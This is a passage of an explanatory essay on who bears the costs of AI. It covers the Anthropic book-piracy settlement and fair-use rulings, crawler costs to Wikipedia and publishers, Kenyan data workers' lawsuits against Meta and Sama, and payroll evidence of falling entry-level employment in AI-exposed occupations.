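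None of this shows that refusals push data centers into the countryside, because these are separate projects and developers are proposing more data centers almost everywhere. Following each refused developer to its next application would give better evidence. In one such case, Project Blue stayed on the same 290 acres.

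## The Anthropic book settlement and the people whose data trained AI

AI developers also need enormous amounts of writing, and they have taken much of it without asking the writers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, according to the legal newsletter IP Update. Three authors sued in 2024, in Bartz v. Anthropic, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class action settlement in history. But the court had already rejected the authors' argument that a developer must pay to train on a book, so the settlement does little for most of the people whose work went into AI models.

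### What the court decided

American copyright law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it someone copied, and whether the copying hurts the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, known as transformative use, is more likely to count as fair use.

In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled separately on each kind of copy Anthropic had made. He called training Claude on the books "exceedingly transformative" and found it fair (quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman, 2025). Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup found this fair too, because each scan replaced a paper copy the company had paid for. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to fill a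 permanent library with pirated copies, which it kept even after deciding never to train on them again (quoted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, but he didn't need to settle that question.

The authors had warned that Claude would help people produce books that compete with theirs. Alsup compared their warning to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model can flood a market far more cheaply than a new generation of writers can. Meta still won because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of lost sales, but Chhabria wrote that training without permission would often be illegal.

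### Which books qualified

The settlement covers 482,460 books. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a book had to be in the versions of two pirate collections that Anthropic downloaded and have an ISBN or the Amazon equivalent. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

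The pirate collections held around seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), so about 7 percent of them qualified. (The true share is probably higher, since two collections of that size are likely to overlap.)

Some authors missed out because their publisher had never registered the book's copyright, even where the contract required it. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that they couldn't fix this afterward, because Anthropic last downloaded pirated books in August 2022. Foreign authors could qualify, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that they are less likely to have registered in the United States. When several Italian publishers objected to the terms, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, replied that copyright owners of unlisted books can still sue.

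That right is worth much less than a place on the list. American law sets damages of $200 to $150,000 per infringed work, but an owner who registered too late generally can't claim them and has to prove an actual loss instead. For one pirated copy, the provable loss might be little more than the price of a book.

Authors received nothing from the settlement for copies of their books that Anthropic bought and scanned. They earned a royalty on those purchases only if the copies were new.

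### One author's share

By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed books. The money divides roughly like this:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Expenses, administration and awards to the three plaintiffs | $20,900,197 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed book | $3,127 |
| Author's half | $1,564 |

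By default, the author and publisher each get half, a split the Authors Guild describes as standard for trade and university press books. Two co-authors would share the author's half and get $782 each. A self-published author, or one whose rights have reverted from the publisher, keeps the full $3,127. Textbooks have no default, so the split depends on the contract.

The actual payments look slightly higher, perhaps because the fund has been earning interest. The first installment was $2,203.56 per book, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). That is about 70 percent of the total, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, which implies a total of about $3,148 per book. Authors with the default split would have received about $1,102 in this first round, which was due to go out in the week of November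 23.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín allowed $101.6 million, which is still 3.75 times what their hours would cost at their usual rates. The cut from $187.5 million to $101.6 million was worth about $195 for each claimed book.

Some authors objected that $3,000 a book was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. At that maximum, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion for the whole list. At $750, the usual minimum and the most common award, it would have owed $362 million. Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement because the authors might have lost at trial, and because an award of many billions might not have survived an appeal. Most owners seem to have agreed, or at least preferred a guaranteed payment. Owners filed claims for 91 percent of the books and withdrew only 1,802 from the settlement.

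### Who bore the $1.5 billion

Anthropic made the payment, and its shareholders probably bore most of the cost. A company can often pass on a cost that rises with each sale, such as electricity, because some sales stop being worthwhile at the old price. But a settlement over past downloads costs the same no matter how many subscriptions the company sells. If higher prices would have earned Anthropic more, it already had reason to charge them before the settlement.

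This argument is weaker for a company short of cash, which may have to cut spending or raise prices to find the money. Anthropic, however, could pay in four installments between October 2025 and September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. Its $81.3 billion stock market listing, more than fifty times the size of the whole settlement, then made the last $450 million due early.

Among the shareholders, the loss fell on those who owned the company when the news came out. Investors who bought shares in the listing already knew about the settlement, so they could pay less. Taxpayers may also have borne some of the cost, since companies can generally deduct damages they pay to private parties. At the federal rate of 21 percent, deducting the full settlement would eventually save Anthropic $315 million in tax.

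### Whether books now cost more

The settlement made piracy expensive but barely changed the price of lawful training data. Anthropic is paying about $3,100 for each listed book. If it had bought and scanned a copy of each for, say, $30, the total would have been about $14.5 million, or 1 percent as much. Under Alsup's ruling, it could then have trained on those copies without paying anything more.

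Anthropic also told the court that it hadn't used the two pirate collections to train any model it released commercially. So the $1.5 billion was a one-time payment for how the company obtained and kept copies, and it didn't include a license for future use. The authors gave up claims about training and copying before August 25, 2025, but they can still sue over anything Claude writes and anything Anthropic has done since.

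Anthropic pirated books partly to save time. Alsup wrote that it could have bought them but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog." A more patient company would have paid for its copies, and each author would have received a few dollars at most. Authors with registered books therefore gained more from the settlement than they would have from those sales. Their larger worry is that AI will reduce their future sales. That risk comes from the training itself, which a slower company could also have done lawfully.

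### Why authors can't bargain one by one

Faivre and Cen note that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 75,000-word novel contains about 100,000 tokens. If Meta had divided $1 billion among everyone who wrote the training text, in proportion to length, the novelist would have received $6.67. A good novel may be worth more per word than an average web page, but it would have to be worth roughly a hundred times more to cover a lawyer's letter. Refusing to let a developer use the novel wouldn't help the novelist much either, because the developer would lose only one part in 150 million of its training data and could carry on without it.

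A class action gets around this by combining many small claims. In Bartz, copyright registration made this much easier because every listed book had a dated certificate that courts presume to be valid, and the records helped the administrators reach possible owners of 99.5 percent of the books. However, a class action depends on a violation of the law, and it mostly resolves claims about past conduct. Some authors asked for a licensing scheme, credit in Claude's answers or the deletion of models, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that the settlement could not provide any of these. In 2011 another judge rejected a settlement over Google's book scanning because it would have given up authors' future claims.

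Collective licenses can set a price for future use. Songwriters have used them for decades. A society licenses thousands of songs to a radio station for one fee and divides the money among its members. A station can do without one song but not without all of them, so the society can bargain. Someone still has to decide what each member gets, and writers who haven't joined may get nothing.

The bigger problem is that a collecting society can only sell licenses for uses its members have a legal right to refuse. If training on a purchased book is fair use, a developer offered an expensive license can buy a $30 copy instead. Coase made the same point about pollution, that payment goes to whoever holds the legal right at the outset.

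Some developers buy licenses because they want clean files, regular updates or protection from lawsuits. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year license to train AI. That is more than an author gets from the Bartz settlement under the default split, and authors could refuse the HarperCollins offer.

### Websites and publishers outside the settlement

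A book has an owner and often a registration number. Much of the other writing that developers collect is on websites, which also have to pay to deliver it to the developers.

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. Most of the growth came from crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, including many that collect training data. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers close to them. Crawlers also fetch millions of obscure pages that must come from its main data centers.

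Wikimedia charges readers nothing, so it can't recover this cost by raising prices. Its donors pay instead, or it has less to spend on other things. It recovers some of the money from developers willing to buy the bulk data feed it sells to large companies.

Publishers can also lose readers when a search engine or chatbot answers a question without sending anyone to the source. The Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of searches without an AI summary, but in only 8 percent of searches with one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a source inside it 1 percent of the time. The difference may overstate the effect of the summaries, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle. Still, Wikimedia reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen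 by about 8 percent in a year, and it blamed AI answers and a shift toward social video. AI answers have spread since then, so the losses may now be larger.

The two costs differ in the same way as smoke and electricity prices in the first section. Serving a crawler uses up computing and bandwidth that nobody gets back. When a reader stays with a chatbot instead of visiting a publisher's site, most of the publisher's loss is someone else's gain, since the reader saves time and the AI company keeps a customer, so this cost is closer to a price effect on bystanders. But if publishers earn too little to keep reporting, readers eventually lose too, and the AI companies have less to summarize.

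### The developers' case

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that training is a lawful use that benefits everyone. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company published excerpts from 20 court briefs supporting this view in October 2026. The signers include library associations, the American Council of the Blind, computer scientists and a venture capital firm. Their main legal argument is that a developer analyzes the works to build something new and doesn't hand them to readers. Copyright has never given authors control over the facts and patterns that others learn from their books.

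*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in support of neither side, adds that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Sag, who teaches law at Emory University, also argues that existing licenses don't prove that authors have lost a market, because developers may have paid for access to files or to avoid being sued. The alleged harm is partly circular, since an author loses a license fee only if the law entitles the author to one.

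An author who isn't paid for the use of their work in training doesn't necessarily bear a cost. A novelist whose sales haven't changed is no worse off than if nobody had built the model. The novelist has missed a gain, which may be unfair, but this analysis doesn't count it as a loss. A translator whose clients now use AI, however, has lost income, whatever the courts decide about training.

Supporters of fair use, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warn that license fees would favor the richest companies. This concern is reasonable for upfront fees. Licensing a million books at $3,000 each would cost $3 billion, which a few companies could afford but a university or start-up could not. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would be less of a barrier because a small developer would owe little.

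The other side has evidence that licensing can work, at least for large collections. Developers have signed deals with many publishers. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a brief in which the Human Consent Foundation and a Hollywood talent agency argue that training licenses are workable. The publisher deals don't show that a developer could find and pay everyone who has written a web page. Sag's objection is strongest for those people, who are also the least likely to sue.

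### The courts in late 2026

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had used Westlaw, a legal research service, to help train a search engine for lawyers. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described how contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions and answers for ROSS, basing the questions on thousands of Westlaw's short summaries of points of law. A lower court found that the contractors had clearly copied 2,243 of the summaries. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that this wasn't fair use, because ROSS had used the summaries for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

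The ruling doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, because ROSS's system returned passages from court opinions rather than writing new text. The decision also doesn't bind courts in California or New York. It suggests that a developer faces the most legal risk when its product replaces the source it learned from. ROSS closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, so winning may bring Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, very little money.

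The largest pending case combines lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan must decide whether to rule on fair use without a trial. On November 6, he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Law360 reported in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* that the federal government supports the companies' fair use defense.

The news publishers object both to training and to chatbots fetching current articles to answer questions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Judge Stein could rule differently on the two. Wikimedia's brief argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A ruling that followed this view would help publishers of current news more than writers of old books, because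 the developer would have to keep paying for each new article.

The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. If Stein or a jury agreed on all of them, damages at the $750 minimum per work would come to $8.1 billion. Most of the money would go to the publishers rather than the reporters, who usually don't own what they write for an employer.

### Licenses, crawling charges and levies

Developers could pay for data in several ways, and each would send the money to different people.

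| | Who pays | Who receives the money | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing deals | Developers that want a collection or fear a lawsuit | Large publishers and platforms, and authors whose contracts give them a share | Small websites, and people who post on someone else's platform |
| Charges for crawling | Developers whose crawlers can't get in for free | Website operators, for each page a crawler fetches | People whose work developers have already copied |
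| Levies | Every developer the law covers | Creators, according to a formula | Creators the formula leaves out |

Licensing deals go to whoever controls a large collection of data. Reddit reportedly agreed in 2024 to let Google train on its users' posts for about $60 million a year, none of which goes to the users. Authors may get a share of a publisher's deal, as in HarperCollins's offer, but only if their contracts or the publisher allow it.

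Charging crawlers could bring money to smaller sites. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, began testing a system that lets a site demand a fee before a crawler can read a page. A site that charged a tenth of a cent per request would earn $100,000 from 100 million requests a year, if the crawlers kept visiting. The system would suit Wikimedia well because the fees would rise with the load on its servers. It works less well against crawlers that disguise themselves, and it can't charge for copies that developers made years ago.

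A levy wouldn't require anyone to prove which works a developer had used. Many European countries already add one to the price of devices that can copy music and films, and collecting societies divide the money among artists. For AI, a levy of $1 billion a year shared equally among 10 million creators would give each $100. That is less than a tenth of one author's share in Bartz, but it would come every year and could include people who never registered their work. Developers could pass some of the levy on to their customers, especially if it rose with sales. Even a generous copyright levy would leave out people paid to label training data, because they don't own what they produced.

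## Data workers in Kenya

Many data workers in Nairobi have worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that has labelled data for OpenAI and screened Facebook posts for Meta. Clients pay Sama, which pays the workers. If the material makes a worker ill, the worker bears that cost unless a court or a law shifts it to someone else. Former Sama workers have been trying since 2022 to get Kenyan courts to make Meta bear it.

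### What the work is

Some data workers label examples, for instance by drawing boxes around pedestrians in a video so that a model can learn to recognize them. Others pick the better of two chatbot answers, and the developer uses thousands of these choices to train the model to give answers people prefer. Still others read or watch violent and sexual material and label what it contains so that a filter can learn to detect it.

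Content moderators do a similar job for social networks, checking posts that users have reported. Their work is more a part of running Facebook than of building AI. But moderators have brought most of the Kenyan lawsuits, and the main legal question in those cases, whether a foreign client is responsible for its contractor's workers, applies equally to labelling.

### From $12.50 an hour to $1.32

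The best-documented payment chain is several years old. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on contracts, payslips and interviews with four workers. In November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending Sama passages of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder and torture. About three dozen people labelled them. Sama disputes some of the workers' figures, so the table gives both versions. The last two rows assume that Sama billed for all nine hours of a shift.

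| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paid Sama, per hour | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Workers took home, per hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| OpenAI's cost per passage | $0.45 to $0.75 | $1.61 |
| Lowest-paid worker's take-home per passage | $0.05 to $0.08 | $0.19 |

The lowest-paid workers therefore took home 11 or 12 percent of what OpenAI paid. Sama also had to cover taxes, offices, team leaders and quality checks out of the $12.50, so the rest wasn't all profit.

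Because OpenAI paid by the hour, it got more labels for its money when people worked faster. A junior worker who beat every target earned $1.44 an hour instead of $1.32, or 9 percent more. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and counselling to Sama. Workers said the pressure to produce left them little time for counselling, while Sama said its therapists were available at any time.

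Junior workers earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. This addition came to roughly 40 cents an hour for the risk of psychological harm.

Sama canceled its labelling work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which OpenAI asked it to collect sexual and violent images, some of them illegal. OpenAI said it never meant to request the illegal ones. Most of the labellers moved to other work without the $70 monthly bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

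### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

The labor rights group Equidem interviewed 113 labellers and moderators in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines for its 2025 report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* and recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm. The group didn't choose its interviewees at random, so the report can't show how common such harm is.

*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that 30 former Sama workers sued in August 2026 over a project in which they labelled video from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to train Meta's AI. One worker says that every clip on the first day was sexual, and that the job description hadn't mentioned sexual content. A schedule filed in court shows seven-hour shifts with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. By January 2026, shifts lasted 8 hours 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break.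 The workers also filed an exit form that forbids them to discuss the company for five years. No court has tested these claims yet.

Meta ended its contract with Sama that spring. After trying and failing to keep the work, Sama gave notice to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, noted that a few American technology companies supply much of the work in Kenya's outsourcing industry.

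### Why the cost stays with the workers

The tax formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how a cost is split when clients can leave more easily than workers can. Suppose Kenya required counselling that added $1 to the cost of each hour of labelling. If clients, as buyers, can easily send the work elsewhere, the size of their demand elasticity might be 2. If workers, as sellers, have few other options, their supply elasticity might be 0.5. The client's share is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20 cents, and the worker loses the other 80 cents through lower pay. Nobody has measured these elasticities in Nairobi, but there is evidence that clients can leave easily and that workers have few other options.

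Clients can move their work out of Kenya, but the workers have fewer choices. *Kenya*, a study of technology lobbying published by the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after the first lawsuits. In their court petition, the moderators said they came from poor backgrounds and needed the money, and some were migrants (The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*). When Meta closed the moderation center in 2023, many lost their work permits along with their jobs. One moderator interviewed for *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) had taught science to university students.

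It is even harder for workers to get their employer to compensate them for psychological harm than to pay for counselling, because the harm can outlast the contract. A worker who falls ill a year after it ends can no longer bargain with the employer. While employed, some moderators had medical cover of only 50,000 shillings, about $390 at the 2026 exchange rate.

Subcontracting also makes it hard to see which companies are at the top of the chain. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io traced chains of contractors up to Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, in a study described by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Personaldata.io's director said subcontractors can profit by hiring where governments enforce workers' rights less strictly.

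Competition between AI developers explains only part of this. OpenAI's contract predates the rush that followed ChatGPT, and Sama was already recruiting moderators in 2019. A developer in a hurry has more reason to demand fast work and to drop a project suddenly. The longer shifts of January 2026 are consistent with that pressure, but also with a contractor trying to cut its costs.

### Does the pay make up for it?

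Sama told the Associated Press in 2023 that its pay was four times the local minimum wage. Moderators earned $429 a month, according to *Facebook content moderators in Kenya call the work 'torture'*, the agency's report as carried by Daily Excelsior. But Kenya has different minimum wages for different jobs. The minimum for a Nairobi receptionist was $1.52 an hour when OpenAI's labellers were taking home as little as $1.32 after tax, so the gap before tax was smaller or may not have existed. Sama's claim is plausible for the moderators but fits the lowest-paid labellers much less well.

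Good pay could leave most of the workforce better off while those who fall ill end up worse off than if they had never taken the job. A worker who stays two years in a job that pays $200 a month more than the alternative gains $4,800. If that worker is then too ill to work for two years, and would otherwise have earned $229 a month, the loss is about $5,500.

Economists expect dangerous jobs to pay more, because people who know the danger in advance will hold out for more money. But one moderator says nobody at the interview warned him what he would see. On his first day he watched a video of militants killing five men, and he stayed because he didn't want to lose the job.

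Some data work elsewhere pays very well. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train AI, said in 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. Their answers are worth more to a developer, and they can return to a well-paid profession if they dislike the terms. But labelling doesn't always pay well in rich countries. A 2025 American union survey of 160 data workers found median pay of $15 an hour.

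The pay gap for moderators is harder to explain by differences in skill. In their lawsuit, the moderators claim that those in Europe and the United States earn $18 to $20 an hour, while those in Kenya earn about $2.20. Living costs are much lower in Nairobi, but probably not by a factor of eight.

### The cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support. In March 2023, after Meta closed the center, 183 moderators brought a second case over their dismissal. They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta replied in both cases that it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ moderators.

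Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes how the courts rejected Meta's objection to their jurisdiction. In February 2023, a labor court judge kept Meta in Motaung's case, partly because it earns advertising revenue in Kenya. In the second case, another judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead. It ruled that Kenyan courts can hear the claims but did not decide whether Meta owes anything.

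The moderators' medical evidence comes from the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya, who examined 140 of them about a year after they had stopped moderating and found that many still had signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and major depression (News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*). The Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused ‘severe PTSD’* reports that more than 140 of about 190 had severe PTSD and other disorders. Clinical examinations are better evidence than questionnaires, but these were done for a lawsuit and had no comparison group. Moderators who were migrants may also have arrived with earlier trauma. At trial, the court will have to decide how much of the illness came from the work.

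The moderators have won court orders but have struggled to benefit from them. In June 2023 a judge ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychiatric care. A speaker in a Tech Policy Press discussion said the companies ignored such orders, but that December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Mediation had failed by then, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In the United States, Meta (then Facebook) settled with its moderators for $52 million in 2020, although many of them also worked for contractors.

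No judge in Kenya had ruled on compensation by late 2026. In November, Mutemi's organization, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation, investigations and stricter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

A third case, brought by Ethiopians who say Facebook spread incitement during the Tigray war, was back in court on November 12. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that the judge accepted the case because Facebook had a review center in Nairobi when the plaintiffs sued. Sama stopped that work three months later. A company that left Kenya before anyone sued might be harder to sue there, unless judges follow the labor court and consider its revenue in Kenya.

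### A bill to make the contractor liable

Two months after the Court of Appeal's decision, the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. According to SOMO, Clause 10 would make outsourcing companies responsible for any claims their workers bring over their employment contracts. A company could not defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work.

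In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had complained about being sued and had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. He promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter" and said the law had already changed, although the bill to change it had not yet passed. The Senate later passed the bill, but it was still before the National Assembly in July 2026. Meta denies lobbying for it.

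Thirty-five technology workers have asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that it makes the local contractor solely liable and that the Senate didn't consult the public (Mutura, 2025, *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*). The majority leader in the National Assembly, Kimani Ichung'wah, describes clause 10 as a way to recognize remote workers as employees (allAfrica, 2026, *Kenya*). A lawyer worried that it would scare off outsourcing companies by giving them too much liability (TechCabal, *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*).

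The clause would help with a small claim, such as a month's unpaid wages, because the worker would know exactly whom to sue. It would be a poor remedy for lasting illness. The 30 workers in the August case want a total of 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). Sama's last moderation contract with Facebook was worth $3.9 million. Even a fifth of the workers' claim would exceed that, so a contractor held solely liable could easily be unable to pay.

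### Rules that could move the cost

Joint liability would let an injured worker collect the full award from either the contractor or the client. It would most help workers with serious illnesses, and it would give the client a reason to limit workers' exposure to harmful material. TIME reported that opponents say it would make Kenya less attractive to foreign companies. Meta's move of moderation work to Ghana lends their argument some support, but by April 2025 lawyers were preparing cases for moderators there too.

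A supply-chain duty requires a large company to look for abuses among its contractors, wherever they are, and deal with them. The European Union adopted one in 2024 that also covers foreign companies with large sales in Europe, though it has since narrowed and delayed the duty. A company couldn't avoid such a duty by moving work from Nairobi to Accra. Workers may still not receive compensation, however, because the final version lets each member state decide whether victims can sue.

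Minimum standards cost little compared with what clients pay. Doubling the lowest take-home pay on the OpenAI project would have added $1.32 to the $12.50 rate, or about 11 percent, before tax. When there are only a few buyers, they can hold wages below what the work is worth to them, so a higher minimum need not reduce employment. But Kenya competes with Uganda and Ghana more than with California, and contractors in those two countries could still offer a lower price. Standards shared across several countries would be harder to undercut.

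Unions could also bargain over quotas and counselling, which are hard to write into law. More than 150 moderators working for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union in Nairobi in 2023. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that in June 2026 a Kenyan court gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements. But a union that bargains only with Sama is still limited by what Meta or OpenAI agrees to pay Sama.

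None of these rules guarantees that money will be left after a client leaves. Kenya could follow AEP Ohio and require collateral before work begins. A deposit of $1,000 for each of OpenAI's three dozen labellers would have totalled $36,000, or 18 percent of the $200,000 in contracts, and OpenAI would have got it back if nobody needed treatment. Even a refundable deposit might send some work elsewhere, but the money would still be there for treatment if a client left after workers fell ill.

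## Entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI

People who have nothing to do with building AI can also lose income when it does work that an employer would otherwise have paid them to do. Economists call this displacement. A firm may dismiss someone, or it may choose not to hire another junior programmer, in which case the person it would have hired never finds out. American payroll data suggest that any effect of AI so far has come mostly through hiring and has mostly affected people in their early twenties.

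An occupation's exposure to AI is how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually rate an occupation's tasks one at a time and combine the ratings. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, and home health aides score low. A high score doesn't mean the jobs will disappear. If AI lets a programmer finish twice as much work, an employer might keep half as many programmers, or it might want more software because software has become cheaper.

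### The payroll records

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. In August 2025, three Stanford economists used its records to estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Their November update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), put the decline at 16 percent. Both estimates control for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales.

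In the latest version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

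On the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The figures of 13, 16 and 19 percent don't form a single trend, because the new measure is a plain comparison that doesn't adjust for events at each firm.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of general job loss.

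The records also show that the gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations. Since 2022, these workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the decline has been at least as large as among young workers in the least exposed occupations. If firms had been dismissing them to make room for AI, departures should have risen.

Two other patterns point toward AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand a task over to its Claude models or work on it with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with about 10 percent lower employment at ages 22 to 25, and the effect faded with age. Young workers in the most exposed group also fared worst in states where people use Claude most,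 although those states may differ in other ways.

The gap was still growing in October 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the data monthly. It also shows that 44 percent of women in the sample worked in the most exposed group of occupations, compared with 32 percent of men. But the Lab warns that these are correlations and that causes other than AI probably explain the declines before 2024. The 19 percent figure includes those early declines because it counts from November 2022. The widening since July 2025 is more likely due to AI, since the models had become much more capable by then.

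### Other explanations

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. But they hurt construction, which has little exposure to AI, more than most office work. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after rates started to fall. However, the sensitivity measure is based on data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

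The gap probably wasn't caused mainly by technology companies cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic, or by a 2022 tax change that made programmers more expensive. That change stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development right away. The gap barely changes when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

Hiring during the pandemic wasn't limited to technology, though. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the remaining 17 took employment below its 2018–2019 level on the same relative measure. Since the boom had already unwound by late 2022, over-hiring is a poor explanation for the later decline.

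Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the pandemic disrupted part of recent graduates' education. When the economists adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The effects of education and AI are hard to separate in this data because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent college graduates.

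Remote work is another possible explanation, because beginners learn less when experienced colleagues work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work, but they cite a study of online job profiles in which it explains much of the pattern.

A general hiring slowdown would also hurt beginners most. Employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, although unemployment was 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Most people with jobs are keeping them, but there are few openings for those looking for work. The slowdown probably explains some of young people's trouble, but it doesn't easily explain why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, or why the same gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

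### Surveys that find little effect

The payroll sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll data and 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was within the margin of error.

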